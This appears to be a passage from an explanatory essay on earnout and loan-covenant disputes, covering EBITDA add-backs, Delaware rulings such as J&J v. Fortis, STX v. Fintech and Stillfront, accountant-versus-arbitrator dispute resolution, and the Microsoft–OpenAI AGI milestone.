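In the disputes above, the parties discovered or created a gap after signing. Borrowers often negotiate a flexible definition before signing, by listing amounts they may add back to EBITDA. Some add-backs cover one-time costs, such as the water-testing company's factory move. Others cover savings that the company expects but hasn't made yet.

The water-testing company has $8 million of debt, which must stay below four times its EBITDA. Suppose it counts its newest materials first and expects the new factory to save it $400,000 a year.

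| EBITDA for the loan covenant | Amount | Debt divided by EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Before add-backs | $1.8 million | 4.4 |
| With the cost of moving the factory added back | $2.0 million | 4.0 |
| With the expected savings added as well | $2.4 million | 3.3 |

The company breaks its promise in the first two rows and keeps it comfortably in the third, although its cash is the same in all three. If the company never achieves the savings, the bank will have lost the early warning that a breach would have given.

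Lenders often limit such add-backs to a percentage of EBITDA, and the limit depends on whether EBITDA is measured before or after the add-backs. Suppose EBITDA is $2 million before expected savings and the cap on them is 25%. If the cap is based on EBITDA before the savings, the company can add up to $500,000. If it is based on EBITDA after the savings, the company can add up to *x* million dollars, where *x* = 0.25 × (2 + *x*), or about $667,000. The second definition allows a third more, and if the company can borrow up to four times EBITDA, it could carry about $670,000 more debt.

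Lenders have good reason to allow add-backs. A bank that makes a five-year loan wants to know what the company will earn each year, and subtracting a one-time cost would make the company look permanently weaker than it is. It might also discourage managers from taking on a sensible one-time cost when the company is close to its covenant limit. Dyreng, Vashishtha and Weber (2017), in *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts*, found that earnings as defined in loan agreements predicted future cash flows better than GAAP earnings did.

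That argument is stronger for costs already paid than for expected savings. The bank can inspect the invoice for the factory move, and it can see whether the company "moves" every year. For expected savings, the bank has only the company's forecast, and the company wants that forecast to be high. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings compared the EBITDA that companies projected when they borrowed for acquisitions and buyouts with what they later earned. In the studies it published in 2018 and 2019, companies fell short of their projections by roughly a third, on average, in the second year after the deal.

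The shortfall is large, but missed savings may not explain all of it. Projections also include sales growth, so a company can make every saving it promised and still miss its forecast if a competitor cuts prices. The companies S&P studied also had low credit ratings and heavy debts, so their forecasts may have been more optimistic than most.

A lender that understands a generous definition can respond by charging more interest or setting a lower debt limit, but the definition becomes harder to understand as the list of add-backs grows. *Contractual Complexity in Debt Agreements*, by Badawi, Dyreng, de Fontenay and Hills, uses the definition of EBITDA as its example. A long definition may describe an unusual business accurately, or it may contain an item that nobody on the lender's side thought through, and the lender can't tell which from the length alone. The borrower has the advantage of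 knowing its own plans, so it can present an add-back for restructuring costs as routine when it already intends to restructure every year.

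## How do courts treat conduct that the contract's words allow?

A buyer can apply every definition in the contract correctly and still deprive the sellers of an earnout, for example by moving the acquired company's best salespeople to another division. The sellers then have to challenge the buyer's conduct rather than its calculations. Delaware law, which governs many American acquisitions, gives them three ways to do so.

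| Tool | Where it comes from | What the sellers must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-avoidance clause | The buyer promised not to act in order to reduce the payment | Avoiding the payment was a purpose of the buyer's decision or, under some clauses, the main one |
| Efforts clause | The buyer promised to work toward the target to a stated standard | The buyer fell short of the standard, and this cost the sellers the payment |
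| Implied covenant | Judges read a duty of good faith into every contract | The contract has a gap that nobody could have anticipated, or the buyer abused a discretion it had |

### Purpose and knowledge

A buyer can make a decision that it knows will hurt the earnout without breaching an anti-avoidance clause. When Qinetiq bought the cybersecurity company Cyveillance, it paid $40 million at closing and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached an agreed level. It also promised not to delay or divert revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earnout. Revenue fell short, and the sellers argued that the clause covered any action Qinetiq knew would reduce their chances of an earnout. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq North America* (Strine, 2015). The sellers had to show that Qinetiq acted at least partly to avoid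 the earnout, and the trial judge had found that they failed to do so.

Suppose the water-testing company is on track for EBITDA of $2.5 million, so its buyer would owe an earnout of $2.5 million. The buyer could move some engineers to another of its products, which would reduce the company's EBITDA to $2 million and the earnout to zero.

| Extra profit from the other product | Effect on the buyer, ignoring the earnout | Effect including the earnout saved |
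|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | −$100,000 | +$2.4 million |
| $600,000 | +$100,000 | +$2.6 million |

In the first row, the move makes sense that year only because of the earnout, which is evidence of purpose even without an incriminating email. In the second row, the buyer might have moved the engineers anyway, so the sellers would need evidence that the saving influenced the decision. Under Qinetiq's clause, they could win even if the saving was a minor motive. Most sellers now have less protection, because buyers usually promise only not to act with the primary purpose of harming the earnout.

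Sellers can also lose before they can look for such evidence. In 2021 Fintech bought the business of STX, which supplied software and data to makers of alcoholic drinks. It paid $5.3 million in cash and $1.7 million in units of its parent company, and promised up to $5.5 million more if the business met revenue goals. The contract let Fintech take any action "regardless of any impact whatsoever" on the earnout, unless it acted in bad faith or with the specific intention of reducing the payment (Jenkins, 2024, *Earnouts*).

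STX had been pursuing a contract with Walmart for two or three years before the sale. In April 2023 Walmart invited Fintech to bid for five years of work, which the sellers say would have met the earnout targets. Fintech declined on the day of the deadline, citing an exclusive relationship with a competitor of STX. About two weeks later its chief executive said instead that Fintech had been negotiating with a new investor, General Atlantic, and did not want to endanger that deal.

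Neither reason concerned the earnout. McCarter & English's *A Reminder for Parties to Protect Themselves from Future Risk* explains that the judge saw the decision as a business judgment that the contract left to Fintech. The judge dismissed the case in October 2024, before the sellers could demand Fintech's internal messages, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *STX Business Solutions, LLC v. Financial-Information-Technologies, LLC* (Seitz, 2025). Such an early dismissal is a serious obstacle for sellers, because internal messages are often the best evidence of purpose, as they were in the disputes over Krafton's and Conlon's earnouts.

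The STX contract also made the full $5.5 million due if someone bought enough of Fintech's parent to elect a majority of its board. General Atlantic bought 48.1%, which left the previous controlling owner with an equal stake and equal rights, so that owner gave up sole control but no one else acquired it. On appeal, STX's lawyers argued that the sellers had agreed to wait for their money because they knew who would be in charge (Bracegirdle and Barrett, 2025, *Appellants' Corrected Opening Brief*). They added that the parent had let some insiders' equity vest early because of the deal, so the insiders benefited while STX got nothing. The trial judge had reasoned that the parties could have made the payment due on a loss of sole control but did not.

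### Whose efforts set the standard?

An efforts clause can help sellers who can't prove a motive, but judges need something to compare the buyer's efforts with. Some contracts use the buyer's own practice, a standard that Young Conaway (2024) calls "inward-facing". The evidence is then in the buyer's records, though a buyer that neglects all its products may owe the sellers very little effort. Other contracts use the efforts of similar companies, which avoids that problem but requires the judge to decide which companies are similar.

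The contract for the sale of Ception Therapeutics required the buyer, Cephalon, to make the efforts that a company with the same resources and expertise would make. The sellers sued after Cephalon stopped developing a drug for a disease of the esophagus. In 2018 a Delaware judge let the case proceed because the contract's standard was objective, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Motion To Dismiss Breach of Contract Claim* (2019).

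By 2024 the same judge had found that comparison "unworkable", since no real company faced Cephalon's conditions. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on Meaning of Commercially Reasonable Efforts* (2024), the judge asked instead whether a reasonable company with Cephalon's limitations and risks would have continued in its own interest. JD Supra's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" in Earn-Out Provisions* notes that the judge still considered, as context, several companies that had abandoned drugs after failed trials. Cephalon won, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed the decision.

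A test based on the buyer's interest gives sellers little protection if the buyer is allowed to count the earnout as a cost. Suppose a drug would bring in $100 million after development costs, but its approval would trigger a $120 million payment to the sellers. A buyer that counted the payment would abandon the drug, even though it was otherwise worth developing.

The former shareholders of Syntimmune did better against Alexion, a drug company that AstraZeneca later acquired. Alexion stopped dosing patients in a trial of Syntimmune's drug and never resumed. It cut its estimates of the drug's chance of success in two diseases from 30% and 34% to 10%, and ended the program in December 2021, according to Goodwin (2025). Alexion said early data raised doubts about the drug's safety and commercial prospects. The judge awarded the shareholders $130 million for a milestone that Alexion had reached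 but not paid for. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit* reports that the judge also found that ending the program fell short of the efforts a hypothetical company would typically make.

That left the milestones the drug might have reached if Alexion had continued. In June 2025 the court valued them with a method that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Calculating Earnout Damages* (2025) describes as discounted and probability-weighted. For a single milestone, the calculation is:

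*damages* = *chance of success* × *payment* / (1 + *discount rate*)^*years until due*

For a possible $100 million payment in four years, discounted at 10% a year, the sellers would receive about $20.5 million if the estimated chance of payment is 30%, and about $6.8 million if it is 10%. A buyer that has decided to abandon a drug therefore has an obvious reason to lower its estimate.

### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

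In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion in later earnout payments. Eight of the ten earnout milestones were clearances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and two were sales targets. Auris had iPlatform, a six-armed robot for the operating room, and Monarch, which guides a thin scope into the lungs. J&J's own robot, Verb, was behind schedule. These facts come from the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026).

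Auris's leaders worried that J&J would favor Verb, so they negotiated unusually strong protection. J&J promised to pursue the clearances with the effort it usually gave its "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. It could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit. J&J also promised not to act intending to avoid an earnout payment, and not to base any decision on what a payment would cost. Only one of J&J's own products, an orthopedic robot called Velys, qualified as a priority device.

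Within days of closing, J&J made iPlatform compete against Verb. Over 25 days, surgeons tried seven difficult operations on both robots, and more than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to patch an early prototype. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. J&J had forecast that combining the robots would add a year. Within a year of the merger, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left.

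J&J also dropped Auris's plan to seek clearance for simple operations first, although it had used that approach for Velys, and insisted on starting with a complicated gastric bypass. In 2020 it replaced staff bonuses for the earnout milestones with a bonus for one vaguer clearance with a later deadline.

The sellers also had evidence of motive. When J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer explained that the model still assumed J&J would pay every Auris milestone. The officer said the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". Gorsky approved the combination. J&J wrote the milestones down to zero in early 2020, for a gain of about $984 million. It shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 without submitting it to the FDA.

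J&J argued that the ten factors allowed all of this. LeGrow, who had earlier decided the Dematic case as a trial judge, disagreed. The factors did not let J&J sacrifice the milestones to other business goals, but they did let it choose among reasonable ways of reaching them. For example, J&J spent months trying to persuade the FDA that one use of its Monarch device did not need new trials, but it failed and missed the deadline. The trial judge still considered those efforts reasonable because J&J was trying to reach the milestone.

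### The regulatory route named in the contract

Every FDA milestone in the Auris contract required a "510(k) premarket notification", the usual route to market for a device that closely resembles one already on sale. De Novo, a more demanding route, is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no such match. In August 2019, after the sale had closed, the FDA told J&J and Auris that first-generation surgical robots could no longer use 510(k).

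The change to De Novo review should have made little practical difference. J&J's analysts expected it to add about 60 days, and Auris's schedule for the first milestone had five months to spare. The trial judge, Lori Will, therefore used the implied covenant to treat a De Novo clearance as equivalent to the clearance named in the contract.

The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. De Novo already existed when the parties signed, and the FDA had announced plans to modernize the 510(k) program and warned Auris in October 2018 that 510(k) might not be available for iPlatform. LeGrow held that the implied covenant covers developments that nobody could have anticipated, not unlikely ones that the parties failed to provide for.

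LeGrow cited an earlier case that shows how strict this approach can be. The contract required the drug company Glaxo to pay royalties until the last valid claim in certain patents expired, and it did not count claims that someone had "disclaimed", or formally given up. Glaxo itself disclaimed a key patent to end the royalties. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the contract had dealt with disclaimers.

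Judges have more room to intervene when a contract gives one side discretion over something central to the deal. In *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, an underwriter could cancel a sale if, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made it inadvisable. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the underwriter still had to use that power honestly. STX's lawyers unsuccessfully made a similar argument about Fintech's decision not to bid for the Walmart contract. The argument was even weaker in *Lazard*, because the sellers had asked for promises about staffing, capital and bidding for new work, and Qinetiq had refused them all.

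Auris's former shareholders kept their damages for five other milestones. Once iPlatform had any De Novo clearance, it could serve as the comparison device for its own later 510(k) applications. J&J therefore had to seek a De Novo clearance as a step toward those milestones, even though it would have owed nothing for that first clearance.

| Milestones | Maximum payment | Estimated chance at the merger | Damages at trial | After the appeal |
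|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform's first clearance | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | $0 |
| Five other clearances | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |

The court took the probabilities from both sides' estimates at the time of the merger, before J&J had a reason to make the milestones look unlikely. J&J objected that De Novo applications succeed at best half the time, versus about 85% for 510(k). The court relied instead on evidence about iPlatform itself, because the FDA had already demanded much of the clinical data that usually makes De Novo harder.

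### False statements before signing

Sellers can also sue over what a buyer told them before they agreed to the earnout. On a call in January 2019, Gorsky told Auris's chief executive that a $100 million milestone for Monarch was so certain that J&J regarded it as "effective up front" payment. The milestone required FDA clearance to treat lung tissue with a J&J catheter. A patient in J&J's study of the catheter had died the previous month, and the FDA had opened an investigation that could cause a long delay. J&J's deal team had learned of this ten days before the call, but nobody told Auris until after closing.

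J&J answered that its internal analyses still gave the milestone an 85% chance of being met. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of fraud because J&J had at least been reckless about whether Gorsky's statement was true. The sellers received $60.9 million for this milestone, although J&J had not broken its efforts promise by missing it. The final judgment, including interest and the contract damages, was about $811 million, according to the sellers' lawyers, Selendy Gay (2026).

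A clause limiting the parties' legal remedies did not protect J&J. Delaware courts let a party give up the right to rely on statements outside the contract, but only in clear terms. Auris had not signed a clause giving up that right, although J&J had.

The SwervePay case shows how an estimate can come to look like a fact: the buyers overstated payment volumes by tens of billions of dollars. They owned Ontario Systems, which sold billing and collection software, and wanted SwervePay to process its customers' payments. An investment bank had told them that consumers made $34 billion of payments a year through Ontario's systems. The bank calculated $7.6 billion of that total by assuming that 7,000 hospital billing agents each secured three $175 payments an hour, eight hours a day, 260 days a year. The assumptions came from industry benchmarks that Ontario's co-founder called "averages of averages".

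Ontario's president told SwervePay's founder that $170 billion of payments ran through its system, even though Ontario was then earning a share of revenue on only about $1.25 billion of payments and an executive at the private equity firm buying Ontario doubted the $34 billion figure. The Delaware Court of Chancery awarded the sellers the earnouts they would have received if the buyers' figures had been true. Those damages depended on the promised volume, so the sellers did not have to show that the buyers had run the business badly.

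### Time, cost and uncertain results

Unlike a definition, a court can look back at a decision nobody foresaw and use the messages and forecasts behind it to judge why a party made it, but this takes years.

| Case | Filed | Latest ruling | Result for the sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himawan v. Cephalon | 2018 | January 2025 | Lost |
| J&J v. Fortis | October 2020 | January 2026 | Won most of their claims |
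| SRS v. Alexion | 2020 | August 2026 | Won |
| SwervePay | 2021 | July 2026 | Won |
| STX v. Fintech | January 2024 | June 2025 | Lost without a trial |

Even the winners waited a long time. In August 2026, the judge in the Alexion case was still deciding how to calculate interest on the sums the two sides owed each other (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*). The parties in the J&J case produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before the trial. In another recent case, *Meyers v. Zimmer Biomet*, most of the claims failed in May 2026.

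Sellers in small deals can't afford costs on that scale. Suppose the water-testing company's sellers believe that the buyer's conduct cost them $2.5 million, that a lawsuit would cost $1.5 million, and that they have an even chance of winning. Their expected recovery is $1.25 million, so suing isn't worth it, and the three tools do little to deter a buyer that knows this.

Probability-weighted damages also deter breach less than they might seem to. If a $150 million milestone has an 80% chance of success, a buyer that makes an honest effort can expect to pay $120 million. A buyer that stops trying and loses in court owes about the same, plus interest and legal costs. If the sellers have a 60% chance of winning, the expected damages fall to $72 million. A buyer that still wants the product has good reason to continue, but one that has lost interest can save money by breaking its promise.

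### The case for keeping to the words

The main argument for strict enforcement is that the price already reflects the words the parties agreed on. Qinetiq refused to promise the sellers more staff or capital, and it might have paid less at closing if it had expected a judge to add those promises later. Buyers who can't predict what courts will add may also offer smaller earnouts or none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors* summarizes a similar argument from a brief, that the different FDA routes to market involve very different risks, costs and timing, and that courts should not impose a term that a party would not clearly have accepted.

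The opposing view is that strict enforcement favors whoever controls the business after signing, because that party can look for gaps once it knows which ones matter. Sellers can't list every unlikely event in advance, and almost anything looks foreseeable after it has happened. After the FDA announced plans to modernize 510(k), for example, Auris asked whether iPlatform could still use that route, and the FDA said it could.

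Strict enforcement is easiest to defend when sellers asked for a protection and the buyer refused it, as in *Lazard*. It is harder to defend for the first iPlatform milestone, because the parties don't seem to have bargained over De Novo and J&J would have given up little by including it. But Auris could have protected $400 million by adding "or any other FDA clearance", and it had received a warning about the risk four months before signing.

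## Who should measure the result and settle disputes about it?

Lawsuits like those over Auris and Syntimmune take years, so many earnout contracts send disagreements about the measured result to an independent accountant. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that parties choose this route for speed, expertise and finality. The buyer measures the result first, and the accountant considers only the points the two sides still dispute.

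### From the buyer's statement to the court

The 2020 sale to AM Buyer led to a dispute that went through every stage of the usual procedure. The opinion in *AM Buyer LLC v. Argosy Investment Partners IV, L.P.* (Wallace, 2024) sets out the contract's timetable.

| Step | What the contract required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's statement | A good-faith calculation of EBITDA for the year to June 2021 | The buyer reported that it owed nothing |
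| Records | Separate books, good enough to verify the payment | The accountant found that the buyer had not kept them |
| Objection | A detailed notice within 30 days | The sellers proposed seven adjustments |
| Negotiation | 30 days to settle | The parties did not agree |
| Accountant's decision | A binding report based only on the parties' submissions | The parties hired an accountant in April 2022, who reported in October that the buyer owed an earnout |
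| Court review | Only for fraud or "clear and manifest error" | The buyer lost in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025 |

In 2020 the buyer had also acquired a company called Teknipure, and it told the sellers' advisers that its financial reporting wasn't sophisticated enough to separate out Teknipure's overheads. Any of those overheads left in the accounts of the sellers' former business would lower its EBITDA. The accountant, Jimmy Pappas, gave some of the sellers' positions more weight where the lack of separate books left the facts unclear, since a buyer could otherwise gain by keeping bad records.

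The buyer asked the court to find five errors in the report. Wallace declined to redo the accounting and looked only for an obvious mistake that the result strongly depended on. On appeal, the buyer pointed out that Pappas seemed to have confused two invoices. In *AM Buyer LLC v. Argosy Investment Partners IV, L.P.* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not a manifest error, because the correct calculation would still have given the sellers the maximum earnout. It also held that interest had accrued from five business days after the accountant's report, so the buyer gained little by litigating for almost three more years.

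Failing to raise an item in time can cost a party as much as losing an argument about it. In an earlier earnout dispute, Viacom wanted its accountants to consider a write-down of unsold inventory that it said would change the calculation by $200 million. The accountants refused because Viacom had left the write-down out of its original statement. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026) recounts that the Delaware Supreme Court let the refusal stand in 2013 without deciding whether it was correct. In a 2017 case that Reynolds covers, the construction company Tutor Perini tried to avoid an earnout by arguing that profit reports might have been inaccurate. Nobody had objected to the reports in time, so the judge held Tutor Perini to them.

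### Splitting the difference or picking a side

AM Buyer's contract required the accountant to value each item at or between the two sides' figures. A stricter rule, which baseball uses for some salary disputes, requires the decision-maker to adopt one side's figure unchanged.

Suppose the water-testing company's buyer reports EBITDA of $2.1 million, and an accountant who studied the evidence would put it at $2.4 million. The sellers are deciding whether to claim $2.5 million or $2.9 million. The table shows the earnout they would receive, at five dollars for each dollar of EBITDA above $2 million.

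| Sellers' claim | Accountant awards own estimate, within the range | Accountant awards the midpoint of the range | Accountant must pick the closer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $2.9 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

If the accountant can choose any figure in the range, exaggerating gains the sellers $1 million from an accountant who splits the difference and costs them nothing with one who ignores the exaggeration. If the accountant must pick one side's figure, the same exaggeration costs the sellers $2 million.

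The stricter rule still doesn't make either side entirely honest. Let *b* be the buyer's figure and *s* the sellers'. The accountant picks whichever is closer to their own estimate, so the sellers win if that estimate is above the midpoint:

*expected result* = *b* + (*s* − *b*) × *probability that the estimate exceeds* (*b* + *s*)/2

A higher claim increases what the sellers get if they win but makes winning less likely. Suppose both sides expect the estimate to follow a bell curve around $2.4 million, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If each side chooses its best response to the other, the buyer will claim about $2.275 million and the sellers about $2.525 million, each 1.25 standard deviations from the center. Under the range rule, the sellers have no such reason to limit their claim, because raising it can never lower the award unless it damages their credibility.

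Picking one figure has a drawback, since the accountant in the example has to award a number they believe is wrong. If one choice covers the whole statement, a party can also hide an unreasonable item among several sound ones. Making the accountant choose separately on each item would reduce that problem.

A contract can also discourage exaggeration through the way it assigns the accountant's fee, though some fee clauses do this badly. In the Stillfront contract, the buyer had to pay the whole fee if the accountant awarded more than the buyer had calculated, and the sellers had to pay it otherwise. The fee clause therefore gave a seller with a good claim for $100,000 no reason to ask for that amount rather than $10 million.

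### Expert or arbitrator?

Contracts often call the accountant an "arbitrator", but Delaware judges decide whether the accountant is one by looking at how much authority the parties gave. An arbitrator has powers close to a judge's. If the parties asked the accountant, as a specialist, to decide only a limited question of fact, the process is an expert determination, and the decision is still binding.

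| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scope | A valuation or calculation | All the facts and law needed to settle the dispute |
| Usual procedure | Written submissions, often without a hearing | Rules that let each side present its case |
| Claims that the buyer acted in bad faith | Usually for a court | For the arbitrator, if the clause covers them |
| Later court review | As the contract provides | Very narrow, for example for an arbitrator's undisclosed ties to one side |

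In *ArchKey v. Mona* (2023), a dispute over a purchase price adjustment, the contract called the accountant an arbitrator. Morris James' *Chancery Concludes Accountant Provision in Stock Purchase Agreement Calls for Expert Determination* reports that the judge nevertheless held that the contract provided for an expert determination rather than arbitration. *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the accountant could decide only the items in the objection notice, without a hearing. The contract required a balance sheet prepared in good faith, in line with past practice and under GAAP. The judge was to interpret that requirement, and the accountant was to decide whether the balance sheet met it.

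In practice, interpretation and accounting are hard to separate. AM Buyer's contract had a budget attached, and the parties disagreed about whether the buyer had to follow it or it only showed how to calculate EBITDA. Pappas decided that it set limits on how the buyer should run the business. The courts accepted this apparently legal conclusion because Pappas needed it to resolve the disputed costs. In the 1WorldSync case, by contrast, the judge would not let an accounting firm decide what "recurring revenue" meant. An accountant is more likely to be allowed to interpret a term that is closely tied to accounting, but parties may have to go to court to find out who decides.

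### Can an accountant judge motive?

An accountant can check that a buyer spent $400,000 on marketing and recorded it correctly, but may not be able to tell whether the buyer would have spent $1 million if it had owed no earnout. In the Krafton and J&J cases, judges answered such questions using internal messages and testimony, which an accountant working from spreadsheets and written submissions may never see.

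The Stillfront case shows what can happen when the accountant has to answer anyway. In 2019 Stillfront bought the video game company Kixeye for $90 million, plus up to $30 million if that year's adjusted EBITDA exceeded $15 million. Stillfront calculated that EBITDA was about $6.7 million. The sellers alleged that it had slashed marketing and raised Kixeye's recorded expenses for the months before the sale. Stillfront had promised not to act in bad faith to reduce the earnout. If it broke that promise, it would owe the full $30 million unless it could prove that the sellers would have earned less.

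The sellers sued in 2021, and the judge sent the whole dispute to an accounting firm, BDO. The contract gave the accountant 30 days, but BDO issued its decision about 16 months after the parties hired it. The accountant held a full-day hearing with no witness testimony, left Stillfront's figures unchanged without making a separate calculation, and found "insufficient evidence of bad faith".

On appeal, the sellers argued that the contract called only for an expert determination, which would have left bad faith to a court. But their lawyer had earlier told the trial judge that there was "no dispute" that the parties had agreed to arbitrate. Traynor held them to that position in February 2026. The Delaware Supreme Court also reasoned that a bad-faith claim was an argument about why the buyer's calculation was wrong, so whoever reviewed the calculation should decide that claim too. The case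 doesn't establish that accountants should usually judge motive. Weinstein and colleagues think the court would probably have found an expert determination if the sellers hadn't conceded the point.

Weinstein and colleagues also expect sellers to prefer arbitration in general, because a decision-maker with broad powers can review more of the buyer's work. That preference makes sense for a seller who mainly disputes the buyer's accounting. Kixeye's sellers complained mainly about the buyer's conduct and most wanted a judge to hear that claim, but an accountant decided it because the accountant's powers were broad.

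They also questioned BDO's independence because Stillfront's law firm, DLA Piper, had approached BDO about work on an unrelated case shortly after the parties hired it. The contract barred any accounting firm with a material relationship to the buyer, the sellers' representative or Kixeye, but did not mention their lawyers. Traynor found no relationship close enough to suggest bias, partly because the unrelated work never went ahead. Large accounting and law firms often deal with each other in this business, so a party that wants a stricter independence rule has to write it into the contract.

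The usual alternative is to divide the dispute. Laster (2026) did so in *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC*, a case about a video monitoring business whose earnout began when recurring revenue passed $2.6 million. The buyer reported $2,436,639. The seller alleged that the buyer had sidelined the founder, who was responsible for 80% of customer relationships, and had pushed some 2023 revenue into January 2024 without a legitimate business reason.

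Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, let the accountant determine the business's revenue, including whether the buyer had properly deferred any of it. The court would decide whether the buyer had broken its promises about running the business. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware court refuses to enforce earn out condition allegedly frustrated by buyer* describes a similar outcome in another case, where an accounting firm could value line items but not decide claims of fraud and wrongful conduct.

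This division sends each question to someone equipped to answer it, but it is slow. The Georgia Security earnout period ended in December 2023, and in August 2026 the court had only just decided which claims could proceed. The accountant still has to wait for the court's rulings.

### Records before objections

A seller with 30 days to object needs the buyer's records within that time. In the Georgia Security case, the buyer first produced documents from a sample of eleven customer accounts. The seller says these revealed at least $215,000 of revenue that the buyer had not counted. If so, recurring revenue was about $2.65 million, above the threshold.

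The contract entitled the seller to see the records the buyer had used and those "reasonably necessary to verify" the payment. The buyer produced about 500 documents but withheld emails about matters such as customer cancellations. Laster allowed the claim over the missing records to proceed in court because an accountant acting as an expert could not order the buyer to produce them.

Arbitration helped Kixeye's sellers more with this part of their dispute. BDO ordered a broad search, and Stillfront handed over more than 10,000 pages. But any item missing from the sellers' original objection had become final, so the sellers could no longer challenge it even if documents that arrived later revealed an error. Weinstein and colleagues suggest listing the records that sellers must receive before objecting, and extending the deadline if the buyer provides them late.

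Some sellers need information long before the final calculation. In December 2024, the consulting firm North Highland bought a technology consultancy in a $180 million deal, about $50 million of which depended on an uncapped earnout based on two years of gross profit. According to *Buyer blocked earnout data after $180M deal, Delaware court finds* (Santiago, 2026), new North Highland projects counted toward the earnout if most of their revenue came from technology or data analytics. The sellers' representative had to identify these projects before North Highland sent proposals to clients.

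North Highland gave the representative filtered lists that left out some regions and accounts and showed only each project's total value. The representative couldn't tell, for example, whether a $1 million project contained $900,000 of data analytics, which would count, or $900,000 of advice on reorganizing a company, which would not. North Highland also insisted that the acquired firm be "meaningfully involved" in a project, a condition that was not in the contract.

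In September 2026 the Court of Chancery ruled that withholding the data breached the implied covenant. It ordered reports every two weeks that divide each project's revenue between technology and other services. Without the data, the sellers couldn't do the job the contract gave them, which may be why their implied covenant claim succeeded when that of Auris's sellers had failed. But the order came 21 months after closing, too late to identify in advance the proposals that had already gone out.

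### Does an outside check change the contract?

An independent accountant gets involved after a dispute has begun, but the buyer's auditor may check the earnout while it is still running. In 2009, SFAS 141(R) took effect and required buyers to publish estimates of what they expected to pay. This gave auditors more to check, because they had to test those estimates if the earnout was large enough to matter to the buyer's accounts.

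*Auditor monitoring and verification in financial contracts* (Allee and Wangerin, 2018) used the rule change to study whether better verification makes accounting-based earnouts more attractive. It compared buyers audited by the four largest audit firms, the Big Four, with other buyers in acquisitions from 2007 to 2010. After the change, having a Big Four auditor was more strongly associated with using an accounting-based earnout. These earnouts also made up a larger part of the price when the buyer had a high-quality auditor.

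This finding is compatible with the overall fall in public companies' use of earnouts after the rule. Suppose the share of deals with accounting-based earnouts fell from 7% to 6% among Big Four clients and from 7% to 4% among other buyers. Comparing the two changes would suggest that Big Four auditors increased the share by two percentage points, even though it fell in both groups.

Several results suggest that verification is the cause. Allee and Wangerin found no similar pattern for earnouts based on events such as FDA approval, which auditors do little to verify. After the rule change, investors also reacted more favorably to earnout deals in which accounting disputes were most likely, especially when the buyer had a Big Four auditor.

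Naming a Big Four firm to settle disputes was associated with greater use of accounting-based earnouts. The association weakened after the rule change, perhaps because routine auditing had partly replaced the need for a trusted arbiter. But the numbers are small. Of 265 accounting-based earnouts, only 26 provided for an independent accounting firm to settle disputes, and 15 of those named a Big Four firm.

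The main difficulty is that buyers choose their auditors. The rule also took effect during a financial crisis, when companies that could afford a Big Four auditor may have coped better than others. Allee and Wangerin's findings held when they matched similar buyers and when they made comparisons within the period after the rule change, but they acknowledge they can't fully rule out other explanations. They also couldn't observe the negotiations in which a seller might have accepted an earnout because of the buyer's auditor.

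Even if verification caused the change, the study measured which contracts people signed and how investors reacted, not whether buyers manipulated fewer results. An auditor tests whether the buyer has fairly estimated what it will owe, and a low estimate may be accurate if the buyer has dismissed the sales team.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and a milestone without a measure

An accountant or auditor can check a result only if the parties have defined it. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology originally covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the decision.

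In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising alongside an ordinary chatbot, or build an extraordinary system and show no profit because it spent all the income on research. Deciding whether a system is "capable" of generating that profit also requires a forecast, so even an audited profit figure might not settle a dispute.

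In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. This took the final decision away from an interested party, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or give the test they would apply. The panel might have had to invent the standard as well as apply it, whereas in *ArchKey* a judge could interpret the standard before an accountant applied it. The companies also made the milestone less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived first.

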